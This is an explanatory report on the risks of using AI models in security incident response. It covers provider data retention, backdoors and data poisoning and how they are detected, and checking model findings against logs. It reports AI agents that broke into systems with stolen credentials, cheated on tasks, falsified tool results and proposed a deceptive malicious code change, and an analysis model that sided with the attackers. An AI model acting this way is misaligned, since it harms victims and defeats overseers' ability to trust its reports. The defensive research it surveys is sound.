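|---|---|---|---|
| Intruder on the analyst's usual laptop | Yes, if the analyst uses it | Yes, if the analyst uses it | Only what the analyst copies back to it |
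| Intruder who controls the company's sign-in system | Yes, if the account depends on it | Yes, if the account depends on it | No |
| Provider's staff who control the server | Yes | No, if the hardware and measured software hold | No provider |
| Someone who can open the server | Yes | Possibly, with an attack like TEE.fail | Yes, but the company guards the room |

A model on an isolated machine is the least exposed to the intruder, but only while the machine stays isolated. A model on an ordinary company server may be more exposed than a hosted one, because the provider's network is at least separate from the one under attack. The model a company can run itself is also weaker and may miss things, so a team might reasonably accept some exposure in return for better answers. It can reduce that exposure by first removing passwords and customers' names from the logs, if the investigation doesn't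 depend on them.

Providers also offer zero data retention, a promise not to keep prompts and answers after handling them. Their servers still process the text in readable form unless they use confidential computing, so the customer is relying on a contract. Providers have a reason to keep some data, because it helps them detect people who use their models for attacks. Kovacs (2026), in *Anthropic Details Response to Security Incidents, Unveils Enterprise Safeguards*, describes a system that combines zero retention with automated monitoring for misuse. But claudenews (2026), in the commentary *Anthropic is drawing a brighter line around “legit” cyber use*, says that organizations that want Anthropic's special access for security work must accept retention, with exceptions for some customers and models. If so, the responders who most need a model that will discuss malware may have to let the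 provider keep their evidence.

### The Cathedral intrusion

In October 2026, AI agents belonging to Cathedral, a security startup founded by former staff of the US Department of Government Efficiency, broke into Anthropic's business systems. Cathedral was taking part in Anthropic's program for outsiders to test its systems and report flaws. *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* (Chowdhary, 2026) reports that the agents got in through other companies' software for administration, sales, human resources and IT. Cathedral says they reached salaries, job offers, meeting transcripts and Slack messages about Anthropic's advanced models.

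Anthropic confirmed that the agents accessed a limited set of its sales, human resources and IT systems. It says they never reached customers' conversations, Claude's responses, source code or model weights. No outside party has confirmed this, but Cathedral doesn't appear to have claimed otherwise. If Anthropic's account is correct, the separation between its office software and the systems that handle prompts held.

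Customers still lost some information. Writing for the South Korean news site iNews24, 서 and 최 (2026), in *[단독] 앤트로픽서 국내 기업 계정 100여 건 유출..."개보위에 정보 유출 신고*, report that the exposed data covered more than 100 South Korean business accounts. It included names, email addresses, account and organization IDs, subscription levels, and figures for usage and spending. A criminal could use such records to write a convincing fake message from Anthropic to the right person. If the usage figures were recent enough, they might also infer from a sudden jump that a customer was conducting an investigation.

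Anthropic and Cathedral disagree about how serious this was and whether Cathedral behaved properly. Anthropic says Cathedral exaggerated the implications for national security, failed to disclose all its testing and broke the program's rules. Cathedral says it kept its access to data to a minimum, in line with good research practice. Anthropic also says its monitoring flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it cut off access the same day. According to 서 and 최, the access happened on October 8 and Anthropic noticed it on October 10. Anthropic later obtained written confirmation from Cathedral that the data had been deleted. Crónica Viva's *EEUU* (2026) adds that Anthropic has no evidence that anyone else exploited the flaws.

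Anthropic told its business customers about the intrusion on November 7, four weeks after noticing it. A customer that began sending logs to Claude on October 11 would have done so without knowing about it. 최 (2026), in *앤트로픽 기업 계정 정보 유출 후폭풍⋯클로드 고객 기업들 '노심초사'*, reports that even after the notice, Samsung SDS and LG CNS, two large IT companies that use Claude, said they could not confirm whether the leak included them.

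Attestation would not have helped, because the exposed records were in business software, not on the machines that run the model. A customer that uses a hosted model therefore depends on the provider's sales and IT suppliers to keep its account details private. It also depends on the provider's internal barriers to keep an intruder in that software from reaching the customer's evidence. Neither Anthropic nor Cathedral has named the suppliers, so a customer cannot check whether it uses the same software.

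## What testing can show about hidden behaviour in a model

A company can use digests, signatures and attestation to establish that it is running the model it chose on the machine it chose. But the developer, or someone who influenced the training, may have put hidden behaviour into the model before anyone signed it. The company has to examine the model itself to look for such behaviour. Computer scientists have known of a similar problem with compilers for decades.

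### Thompson's compiler and Wheeler's check

Thompson's Turing Award lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984), describes a compiler with a fault that nobody could find by reading its source code, the text that programmers write. Thompson changed a compiler so that whenever it compiled the Unix login program, it added a password that only he knew. Anyone who read the compiler's source would have noticed this change, so he added a second one, which made the compiler insert both changes whenever it compiled a new copy of itself. He compiled this version once, installed it and deleted both changes from the source. Every compiler built from the clean source still had the fault, because the installed compiler put it back.

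Thompson's moral was "You can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself." Wheeler (2010), in *Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, reports that Thompson tried the attack on another group at Bell Labs, which never detected it. Wheeler's own answer is a check that uses a second, unrelated compiler:

1. Compile the suspect compiler's source code with the second compiler. This produces a new compiler, which should do exactly what the source code specifies.
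2. Use the new compiler to compile the same source code again.
3. Compare the result, bit for bit, with the suspect compiler.

The test is whether c(S, c(S, T)) = A, where S is the source code, A is the suspect compiler, T is the second compiler, and c(S, X) is the result of compiling S with X. The suspect compiler takes no part in either compilation, so it can't reinsert anything. If the files match, the source code accurately describes the suspect compiler, and people can look for faults by reading the source. The second compiler may contain malicious code, as long as that code doesn't affect these compilations. Wheeler demonstrated the method on a small compiler called tcc, with the widely used gcc as the second compiler.

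### Why the check does not transfer to models

Wheeler's method needs the source code, an independent way to build the program, and a process that gives the same output every time. A trained model's nearest equivalent to source code is its training data and training program, and developers rarely publish all of the data. For example, NVIDIA offers the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.2 to its customers and lists the size and collection method of its training data as undisclosed.

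Even with the data, few organizations could afford to retrain a large model, and the copy probably wouldn't match the original. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024) reports that training gave different results on three types of graphics chip, even with the same software version and random seed, and settings meant to remove randomness. A perfect match would also prove less than it does for a compiler, whose source a programmer can read to see what it does. Nobody can read billions of words of training data and work out how the model will behave.

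*Backdoor Detection through Replicated Execution of Outsourced Training* (Jia, Wyllie and colleagues, 2025) describes a looser version of the idea. A customer hires several cloud companies to train a model, assigns randomly chosen parts of the training to more than one of them, and compares the results. Honest trainers return similar models, while a trainer that is also teaching the model something else returns a measurably different one. When half the companies were malicious, the method identified 99.6% of the malicious ones. It works only if the customer has the training data and the malicious companies don't cooperate with each other. A hospital that downloads a finished model can't use this method, because it has no training runs to compare.

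### Backdoors and poisoned data

A model with a backdoor behaves normally until its trigger appears, so ordinary tests can miss the hidden behaviour. The trigger can be a code word, but *You Are the Trigger* (2026) describes stranger ones, such as several short strings spread across a conversation, or further training of the model. During an incident, an intruder who knew the trigger could use it as a username, and the model might then leave that account out of its report.

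The attacker need not work for the developer, because developers collect much of their training data from the public web, where anyone can post a document. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data. Each document contained ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then gibberish, to teach the model to produce gibberish whenever the phrase appeared.

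The attack failed with 100 documents and worked with 250, whatever the size of the model, even though the largest models were trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of the largest models' training data. Researchers had previously assumed that an attacker needed to control a fixed percentage of the training data, which would be impractical for a large model.

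Producing gibberish is a simple behaviour, though, and a model might need more examples to learn to conceal one account in an otherwise accurate report. The models were also far smaller than today's leading ones. In a related experiment, further training on clean data slowly weakened the backdoor.

Developers could try to catch poisoned data by training a small model on each new dataset and testing that model. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, found that this can fail. They told a small open-weight model, Qwen3-8B, to answer only in German, and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German. A fresh copy trained on these lists alone never answered in German. The researchers then added 100,000 similar lists that the ordinary model had written for other users. A copy trained on the mixture answered in German 72%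 of the time when a prompt mentioned Michael, and never otherwise.

Their explanation is that if every example mentions Michael, nothing in the data shows that the name matters, and the clean lists supply the contrast. The effect also occurred with harmful behaviour. The researchers used examples of an assistant gaming the scoring of its tasks, each with a prompt that requested this behaviour and served as the trigger. Adding clean examples raised the rate of misaligned answers under that prompt from 6.7% to 15.7%. In these experiments, the clean data had to resemble the poisoned data closely, and unrelated instruction data did not produce the effect on its own.

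*Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso et al., Anthropic, 2026) likewise showed that training data can pass a safety screen and still make a model misaligned. A company that trains a model further on a purchased dataset and its own incident records should therefore test the finished model, even if each dataset looked harmless on its own.

### How well detection works

Anyone who has the weights can search for a backdoor directly. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes a scanner that relies on three tendencies of backdoored models. They often repeat pieces of the data used to poison them, including the trigger, when a tester prompts them with chat formatting markers. The trigger also draws the model's attention away from the rest of the prompt and makes its output less varied. Part of a trigger often works as well as the whole,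 so the scanner doesn't have to find the exact phrase.

*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that a scanner caught 36 of 41 poisoned models whose backdoor produced a fixed output, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. The scanner did less well when the output varied, as it would if a trigger made a model write insecure code.

Triggers are harder to find when they are topics. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested whether a model would leak its trigger when the trigger was obsessive talk about Harry Potter or a similar franchise. Only one of the 512 passages that the model generated without a prompt was related to the backdoor.

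The largest test, *ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026), built about 800 backdoored models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters and assumed that the defender had the weights and knew which harmful behaviour to look for. Its best method tried about 24,000 words and fragments one at a time and ranked them by how often they set off the behaviour. The real trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 cases and in the top three in 17.

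A real defender would probably do worse than the researchers, who had put the real trigger on the list of candidates and tried each candidate in the position the trigger had occupied during training. Three other, more sophisticated search methods never found the trigger. False leads were also common. In one model that labelled requests as safe or unsafe, 97% of random candidates changed the label. Hughes and colleagues conclude that no method reliably finds every backdoor. The backdoor they considered stealthiest had no trigger word and made the model write negatively about a particular person whenever that person came up.

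Detection is also harder when the attacker knows the method. In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, Khilar (2026) identified part of the trigger from the weights alone for all 14 ordinary backdoors tested on two small models. When Khilar trained models to evade detection, the method's rule for picking the trigger failed, although traces remained in the weights.

Some networks can contain backdoors that no detector can reliably find. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, proved that for one class of network, a trainer can plant a backdoor that leaves the weights statistically almost indistinguishable from those of an honestly trained network. The proof requires a first layer of fixed random numbers, which ordinary language models don't have. Earlier constructions that do cover language models are far from practical.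 The proof is therefore a reason not to expect a scanner that works on every network, but it gives little indication of the chance of finding a backdoor in any particular model.

A defender can also monitor a model while it runs. *Compositional Threat Analysis* cites probes that read a model's internal activity to detect when it is about to misbehave. In tests on models with planted backdoors, the probes ranked a case where the backdoor was triggered above a normal one more than 99% of the time. Responders need access to the model's weights to use the probes, but they don't need to know the trigger. The probes could therefore be used during an incident, if they work as well on backdoors that someone has tried to conceal.

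### What 300 clean trials establish

Suppose a company gives a model 300 test cases and it handles all of them correctly. If the model fails each case with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰, which is about 5% when *p* is 1%. The company can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%. As a rule of thumb, the limit after *n* trials without a failure is 3/*n*, so a limit of 0.1% takes about 3,000 trials. The rule is less accurate when *n* is small. Microsoft's scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but the exact limit for 13 trials is 21%, so its true false-alarm rate could still be fairly high.

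A limit of 1% may not be very reassuring either. If a model judged three million log lines one at a time, a failure rate just under 1% would mean almost 30,000 mistakes.

The calculation also assumes that the test cases are a random sample of the cases the model will meet. An adversary can choose a trigger that no such sample would contain. If the trigger is three tokens in a row from a vocabulary of 100,000, there are 10¹⁵ possibilities, and a tester who tried a million a second would need about 32 years to try them all. The model would pass the company's 300 cases whether or not it had this backdoor, so if the company put the chance of such a backdoor at 2% before the test, it should still put it at about 2% afterwards. Wheeler similarly argued that comparing two compilers on random test programs is extremely unlikely to expose a Trojan like Thompson's.

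Searching for partial triggers makes testers more likely to find hidden behaviour, unless the attacker has trained the model to ignore inputs that don't match the trigger exactly. Ordinary tests are more useful for triggers that occur in everyday work, such as the customer's name or country.

### The dispute over GLM-5.2

The Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June 2026, and Hugging Face used it to investigate the July intrusion after hosted models refused to help. Udinmwen (2026) reported in *Chinese GLM-5.2 steals the spotlight after Hugging Face breach* that the United States was considering a ban on open-weight AI as the model gained publicity.

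Those who distrust the model can point out that Z.ai could have planted a backdoor and that no outsider can rule one out. They can also cite *Chinese AI Writes Weaker Code for Beijing's Adversaries* (Luria, 2026), which reports that another Chinese model, Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder, was 19% more likely to write a hackable program for "a US defense contractor" than for a Chinese one. When the customer was a pro-democracy group in Hong Kong, the program was 28% more likely to expose each user's private data to all the others.

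Luria's company, Hirundo, sells a service that removes such behaviour, so it benefits from the finding. Hirundo attributes the gap to the model's political training, and the gap closed when the company removed the effects of that training. The gap could be an unintended side effect, but a responder who has to run the code will care more about the flaws than the motive. It is also hard to measure. If 20% of the programs for the Chinese contractor were hackable, a 19% increase would make it about 24% for the American one, and a tester would need about 1,850 programs for each customer to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

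Many people suspected a backdoor when a Qwen model attempted an upload to a server in Beijing. Check Point investigated by replaying the moment 64 times (*Backdoor or Confused Agent?*, 2026). A replay can show how often a model repeats an action in the same circumstances, but repetition alone doesn't prove that anyone planned the action.

*Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, covers the Chinese open-weight model's capabilities, security and safeguards. It lists no search for hidden triggers, so it doesn't show whether the model has a backdoor. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release, but less capable than the best American models. It solved 39% of a set of difficult security puzzles, compared with 48% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 71% for GPT-5.5.

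CAISI tried publicly available attacks on GLM-5.2 running as an agent, and none of them hijacked it. The model held out longer against attacks tailored to it than other open-weight models did, but not as long as the American closed models. It never refused on ten tasks that involved developing attacks on software. CAISI counts this as a weakness in the model's safeguards, though it may help a responder who needs to analyse an attack.

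The case for using GLM-5.2 is mainly practical. A company can download the weights and run them on machines with no network connection, so the model could not follow a hidden instruction to send data to Beijing. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that in separate evaluations by the companies Graphistry and Semgrep, GLM-5.2 performed about as well as leading American models at investigating security incidents and finding flaws. Nobody appears to have documented a deliberately planted backdoor in it. That is weak evidence that none exists, because detection methods are limited, but many people have had the weights since June and had reason to look.

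How much a backdoor matters also depends on who the intruder is. A ransomware gang with no link to Z.ai wouldn't know a secret trigger, unless it had poisoned the training data itself. An organization targeted by Chinese state hackers has more reason to worry. But a backdoor triggered by the victim's name or country would activate without the intruder doing anything.

### The same questions for American models

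American developers also train on text from the public web, so they face the same risk from poisoned documents, and an employee of a developer in any country could plant a backdoor. Microsoft's scanner needs a model's weights, so customers of a closed American model can't use it and depend on the provider's own tests. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) describe one such test at Anthropic. A person working with an automated auditing agent examined five models and identified the three that Anthropic had trained to sabotage its work, without flagging the two harmless ones. This is useful evidence, but the three models had not been trained to conceal their sabotage, and a real attacker would probably include that training.

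A supplier's nationality may not show where its model came from. Luria reports that the coding tool Cursor and the legal service Harvey, both American, have built models on Kimi, from the Chinese company Moonshot, and that Thomson Reuters' in-house model is derived from Qwen. A buyer who wants to avoid Chinese models has to ask which base model a product uses.

Sherman (2026), in *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence*, accepts that Chinese models could contain backdoors but argues against sorting models into good and bad by country. He points out that in July American models attacked an American company, which then defended itself with a Chinese model. A ban on Chinese models would have prevented the company from using the model that worked.

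His argument is stronger for some of the four requirements than for others. The table compares GLM-5.2 on a company's isolated machines with an American model on its provider's servers.

| Requirement | GLM-5.2 on isolated machines | Hosted American model |
|---|---|---|
| Sound conclusions | A backdoor could hide evidence; the company can scan the weights | A backdoor could hide evidence; only the provider can scan the weights |
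| Safe actions | A backdoor could put a flaw in a recovery script | Same risk |
| Confidential evidence | No data leaves unless someone carries it out | The provider receives the logs |
| Availability | Z.ai cannot withdraw the downloaded copy | The provider can refuse or withdraw service |

Responders therefore have reason to limit what they accept from GLM-5.2 without checking, especially code, because it may have hidden behaviour. That possibility is a poor reason to send confidential logs to someone else's servers. The entry for confidentiality would change completely if the company connected GLM-5.2 to the internet or used Z.ai's hosted service.

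### Tests to run before an incident

A company can't test for every trigger, but it can test how a model performs on the work it will do. The company's own past incidents are the best material. It can give the model the raw logs from a closed case and compare the model's answer with what investigators found. The cases should be unpublished, since the model's training data may include public accounts. Some logs should come from weeks without an intrusion, because a model that always reports an intruder is of little use.

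Old cases contain only the mistakes and tricks that occurred at the time, so testers should also plant errors. They can shift one server's clock by an hour, delete a day of records, or add a colleague's confident but wrong note about how the intruder got in. A good answer would point out the gap or the contradiction. Testers know how many errors they planted, so they can calculate a detection rate. If the model reports 34 of 40, the rate is 85%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 71% to 93%. They can run these cases alongside the planted instructions and false claims that test for prompt injection.

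The Qwen3-Coder result suggests running some cases twice, with the company's name and country changed the second time. The date is also worth changing, because one of the triggers in *ToxScreen* was a statement that the year was 2027. Until January, a model with a similar backdoor would pass every test that used the real date. Any consistent difference between the two runs needs an explanation before responders rely on the model. For an open-weight model, the company can also run a backdoor scanner, which Microsoft recommends using as one defence among several.

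The team should then disconnect the machine from the network and work through a complete case. Software around the model may need a licence server or try to download a missing file, and it is better to find this out before a breach. A second run, on a test network that records and blocks outgoing connections, shows what the software tries to reach. Most attempts will probably be harmless update checks, but the team can investigate any it doesn't recognize. This run should use synthetic logs in case the block fails.

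Another check, based on Wheeler's use of a second compiler, is to give the same cases to models from two developers. A trigger planted in one model is unlikely to work in an unrelated one, so a person can investigate the cases where they disagree. The models must be unrelated for this to work. Luria cites a figure of 70% for the share of newly fine-tuned models that start from a Chinese base, so two products with different names may share a base model and its faults.

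Test results apply only to the version of the model that was tested. CAISI tested a compressed copy of GLM-5.2, so a company that uses a different compression should run its own test cases on the copy it uses. Z.ai had announced a successor, GLM-5.3, by August, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). The company should store the test results with the model's digest, the prompts and the settings, so responders can confirm they have the same setup. The provider of a hosted model may change it without notice, so the customer can repeat a fixed set of test cases every month and at the start of an incident, using synthetic logs if it doesn't want the provider to see real ones.

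## Checking a model's findings against the evidence

A model can pass every test before an incident and still misread the evidence during one, even if nobody has tampered with the model or the logs. It may name a file that appears nowhere in the evidence, or put two events in the wrong order because one server records local time and another records Coordinated Universal Time (UTC). It may also reach a correct conclusion that the evidence doesn't establish. An investigator who repeats that conclusion to a court or an insurer won't be able to support it with the evidence.

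Some of these errors occurred during the outside review of the July attack on Hugging Face (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). The researchers used AI agents to read about 1,300 transcripts of what each attacking agent wrote and did. One of these analysis agents left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and the researchers didn't notice for some time. Another made up differences between two sets of transcripts.

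### Right answers without support

*Correct Answers, Unsupported Findings* (Yun, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can tell what a record establishes from what it only suggests. The study used saved runs of AI agents that handled payments at a simulated bank. The researchers had asked each agent to write a note before every action, citing the records it relied on by labels such as "in-3". A separate table matched each label to its record.

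In one case, an agent read a bill and then sent money to the account number on it, citing a record by the label in-3. The researchers asked a model whether the account number appeared in the customer's own request, which earlier records contained it, and which of those records the agent cited. With the table, the model could answer the last question because one row linked in-3 to the bill. Without the table, the bill was a good guess, but nothing in the evidence showed what in-3 stood for, so the model should have said the evidence was insufficient. Claude Sonnet 4.6 named the bill both with and without the table.

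The rule for the last question fits on one line. Let H be the set of earlier records that contain the value, B the labels the agent cited, and m(b) the record that label b stands for. The supported answer is

J = H ∩ {m(b) : b in B}

J contains the records that include the value and that the agent cited. If the table that supplies m is missing, nobody can work out J unless H is empty or the agent cited nothing.

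Of the 64 cases, 28 needed the table. Yun and colleagues gave them to Sonnet and to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, with these results:

| Model | Table supplied? | Correctly declined to answer | Supported answer | Unsupported claim | Unsupported claims that were right anyway |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luna | No | 7 | 0 | 21 | 12 |
| Luna | Yes | 0 | 21 | 5 | 0 |
| Sonnet | No | 2 | 0 | 26 | 22 |
| Sonnet | Yes | 0 | 24 | 4 | 0 |

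Across all 64 cases, the number of Sonnet's answers that the evidence justified rose from 26 without the table to 49 with it, while the number that matched the full record rose only from 46 to 49. A test that scored only final answers would have missed most of this improvement. Scores on puzzles with one right answer, such as those CAISI used to compare GLM-5.2 with American models, don't measure whether the evidence justifies an answer.

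The models guessed mainly when part of the evidence was missing. In an earlier experiment on the same cases, the researchers withheld the agents' notes, and both models declined to answer in all 64 cases. When they added the notes but not the table, Luna made 27 unsupported claims and Sonnet made 28. Responders usually have partial records, because logs expire and intruders delete them.

A simple program that matched text and looked up rows in the table gave the justified answer every time. Even with a complete table, the models got between 12 and 16 of the 64 cases wrong. Many of these wrong answers named an extra record, but none named a record that didn't exist. A checker that confirmed only that the cited records exist would have passed all of these wrong answers, so the checker also needs to examine what the records contain.

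The study covers only 13 banking tasks and two models, each of which answered once per case with extended reasoning switched off. A stronger model with reasoning switched on may guess less often. Yun and colleagues also did not test human investigators, so the study doesn't show how much the table would help a person.

### A procedure for tying claims to log lines

Evidence binding means attaching each finding to the exact record that supports it, in a form that someone else can check. A response team could do it in five steps:

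1. Before any model reads the logs, the team makes a read-only copy, records its digest and gives every line a permanent number. Any tool that later shortens or reformats the logs must keep the numbers.
2. The model breaks its report into single claims. For each one it fills in a form with the account, the action, the time, the line number and the exact words it relies on.
3. An ordinary program, with no model in it, opens the stored copy. It confirms that the line exists, that it contains those words, and that the account, action and time match. It converts all times to one time zone before comparing them.
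4. The program marks each claim as supported, contradicted or not established.
5. A person reads the lines and decides whether they justify the conclusion.

Suppose the company that found the 2 a.m. sign-in asks its model what happened next. The sign-in system logs local time, and the database server logs UTC, which is an hour behind. The model's answer contains four claims.

| Model's claim | Line | Program's result | Analyst's ruling |
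|---|---|---|---|
| The administrator's account signed in at 02:00 from a foreign address | 48,211 | Supported | Accepts, since the administrator was asleep |
| That account created a new account, backup2, at 02:14 | 48,390 | Contradicted: helpdesk3 created backup2 | Investigates helpdesk3 |
| The new account read the payroll database at 02:40 | 51,007 | Supported: the line shows 01:40 UTC | Accepts the read, then asks whether it was theft |
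| The intruder ran cleanup.ps1 to delete traces | 52,618 | Not established: the file name appears nowhere in the logs | Rejects |

The model was probably right that the intruder created backup2. But if the analyst had accepted its version of events, the company would have disabled the administrator's account but not helpdesk3, a second account the intruder controlled.

Without the time conversion, the program would have reported that an account read the payroll data 34 minutes before that account existed. An analyst might then have dismissed a true finding as impossible.

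The program can confirm from the payroll line only that backup2 read the database. To decide whether this was theft, the analyst looks at the previous thirty nights and finds that the real backup job uses a different account and runs at 04:00. The analyst then searches the firewall's records for a large outgoing transfer at about 02:40. The program checks all four claims in seconds, which leaves the analyst time for questions like this one.

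The procedure can fail in two ways. The program confirms what a line contains, which doesn't help if the intruder wrote the line. The person may also draw the wrong conclusion from correct facts. OpenAI describes such a case from June 27, two weeks before the Hugging Face breach. After a monitoring tool raised an alarm, responders correctly traced it to agents in a security test called ExploitGym and found that the agents were using an internal package store as a message board and as a way into the network. The on-call staff still advised that there was no need to stop the test. When a decision has such large consequences, a second person should check the same lines.

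### Finding what the model left out

No log line can show that nothing else happened, but sampling can partly check such a claim. Wijk and colleagues used it to find out how much of the attack was covered by their evidence, about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected. They picked 100 messages at random from the attacking agents' message board and had an analysis agent look for the transcript in which an attacker wrote each one. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and the agent found the transcripts for only three of those. OpenAI repeated the exercise with a larger sample and estimated that the selected transcripts held roughly 30% of the relevant activity.

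OpenAI then supplied a much larger set, and the researchers repeated the test. They found the exact action behind 93 of 100 messages and a likely author for six more. One message was unaccounted for, so they could be 95% confident that the agents in the new set wrote at least about 95% of the messages. An AI agent did this tracing too, so a few of the matches may be wrong. Even so, the researchers had learned from the first sample, before they published anything, that they were missing most of the evidence.

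The company could do the same with the accounts that its model cleared. If the model cleared 5,000 accounts, and an analyst checked 300 of them at random and found nothing wrong, the 1% limit for 300 clean trials would still allow for almost 50 bad accounts, and an intruder needs only one to get back in. Sampling is a good way to discover that a model skipped a whole server's logs, but it is likely to overlook a single account that the model missed, so it can't replace changing every password.

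### Asking a second model

Many teams would check one model's findings by asking another. How much this helps depends on whether the two models make the same mistakes. Suppose that each misses a fraction *p* of intrusions and that their errors have correlation *ρ*, where 0 means the errors are unrelated and 1 means the models always fail together. The chance that both miss the same intrusion is

p² + ρ × p(1 − p)

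Suppose two models each miss 10% of intrusions, or 100 out of 1,000. If their errors are independent, both miss the same 1%, or 10 intrusions. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, that rises to 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.09 = 5.5%, or 55 intrusions. The second model then has a 55% chance of missing any intrusion the first has missed.

These figures assume that the team investigates every alarm from either model, including false alarms. A team that acted only when both models raised an alarm would miss more intrusions than it would with one model, because it would ignore every intrusion that either model missed. It would miss 14.5% of intrusions if the models' errors had a correlation of 0.5, and 19% if the errors were independent.

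A company can use closed cases to estimate the correlation between its two models' misses. For example, if each model misses 20 of 200 known intrusions, and 11 of those misses are shared, the shared miss rate is 5.5% and the correlation is 0.5. This estimate is rough, because a few more or fewer shared misses would change it a lot.

The bank study gives some evidence about two models from different developers, Luna and Sonnet. Without the table, Luna made 12 unsupported guesses that happened to be right, and Sonnet made the same guess in 11 of those cases. An investigator who treated agreement as confirmation would have accepted all 11. This overlap doesn't show an unusual link between the models, because they would have shared about nine guesses (12 × 22 ÷ 28) if they had guessed independently at the same rates. They agreed mostly because both make this mistake so often. The totals in the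 table imply that both models made an unsupported claim in at least 19 of the 28 cases.

A second model is therefore least useful for catching errors that most models make. A text-matching program makes different errors from a language model, so it is better for checking whether a line supports a claim. A second model is more useful for questions the program can't answer, such as whether the payroll read has another explanation.

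### When the intruder and the investigator are related

Wijk and Cotra work at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety organization. They used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse the July attack, and estimated that about 5% of the attacking agents had run on that same model. The rest ran on an unreleased OpenAI model, which the researchers could not query because the company had since shut it down.

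The researchers had to use some model because many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens. If the average were two million, a person reading 250 words a minute would need about 100 hours for each transcript, or some 65 working years for all 1,300. The researchers had six days at OpenAI's offices and used about $400,000 worth of free access to Sol.

Wijk and colleagues found that Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. One attacking agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's private code, under a harmless-sounding description. The analysis agent that wrote this up never made clear that the act was malicious and deceptive. When the researchers asked another analysis agent to review the write-up, it moved further from the truth, suggesting that the first agent might have overstated the problem because the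 attacker had approval from the other agents on the message board. With a bias like this, the correlation between two copies of one model may be close to 1, in which case the second copy adds almost nothing.

A model might also deliberately protect related models. The researchers didn't notice Sol lying in its analysis, but they weren't confident that they would have caught a lie. Sol had already cooperated with other agents in activity it knew was out of bounds, and the researchers worried that reading about this might encourage it to do so again.

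A model from another developer would probably have been more independent, but OpenAI would have had to send an unreleased model's raw reasoning to a competitor's servers. An open-weight model running on OpenAI's own machines would have avoided that. Most victims can't deliberately choose a model unrelated to the attacker because, like Hugging Face at first, they don't know what attacked them. A team that suspects an AI intruder can at least give the most important evidence to models from two developers and rely on text matching wherever possible.

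### How OpenAI checked its own models

OpenAI reviewed its models' written reasoning, actions and final outputs from millions of past training and test runs. It found that some of the behaviour behind the attack had grown during training. The models increasingly cheated on tasks and probed the systems around them, and their private messages to each other became more serious. Written reasoning comes from the model under suspicion, so it could be misleading, but the agents in this case seem to have been candid in their reasoning. Wijk and colleagues searched for agents that planned to disguise their reasoning and found none, although they found many that wanted to falsify the record of their actions.

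The two reports seem to disagree on whether any agent succeeded in altering the logs. OpenAI writes that no attempt it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately see. Wijk and colleagues found at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total, with falsified tool results. In one, an agent appeared to run a command that should have printed "REAL", but the transcript shows "SPOOFTEST". The accounts may both be right if the log accurately recorded a false result returned by the agent's hacked machine. Either way, a program that checked claims against that transcript would have marked a false statement as supported. The falsified results the researchers found were small and obvious experiments, but subtler ones would have been harder to find.

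OpenAI also brought in the security company CrowdStrike, which OpenAI says validated key findings. CrowdStrike does not appear to have published its own report. OpenAI had retained it to assist outside lawyers, an arrangement that often keeps such work confidential. Two other outside groups, METR and Redwood, did publish their work. They took no payment apart from free access to Sol, and OpenAI gave them more than a thousand unredacted transcripts.

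Wijk and colleagues had limited independence. OpenAI set the dates under review and could remove non-public information from the report. The agreed scope excluded the quality of OpenAI's investigation and the effectiveness of its safeguards. The reviewers did not see OpenAI's report before publication and did not check its claims. They acknowledge considering whether a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting reviewers, but they stand by their conclusions. Their findings are strong evidence about what the agents did between July 7 and July 13, but provide no evidence about OpenAI's response.

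The same exact strings appeared in records that the two companies had collected separately, so linking their cases required none of this interpretation. On July 20, OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on another company's platform. They contacted Hugging Face, which confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials during its own response. Hugging Face also found the address of OpenAI's package store and the same outside storage account in its investigation.

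### Analysts who stop checking

A procedure that ends with human review works only if the reviewer checks the findings. Wijk and colleagues expected their analysis agents to make mistakes and tried to verify the agents' work. But the agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, and the excerpts they picked out were hard to understand without a lot of context. The researchers write that they had to defer to the agents "to a substantial extent in practice". They believe a competent person with enough time would have avoided most of the agents' errors, but they also say the investigation would have been impossible in the time they had without AI.

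An analyst working in the middle of the night is likely to defer even more, and the program's labels could make this worse. After fifty claims marked "supported", the analyst can easily read the word as "true", when it means only that a log line contains certain words. The form could show the log line first, and the model's interpretation only after the analyst has written down what the line shows. This takes longer, so a team might reserve it for findings that would lead to a major action.

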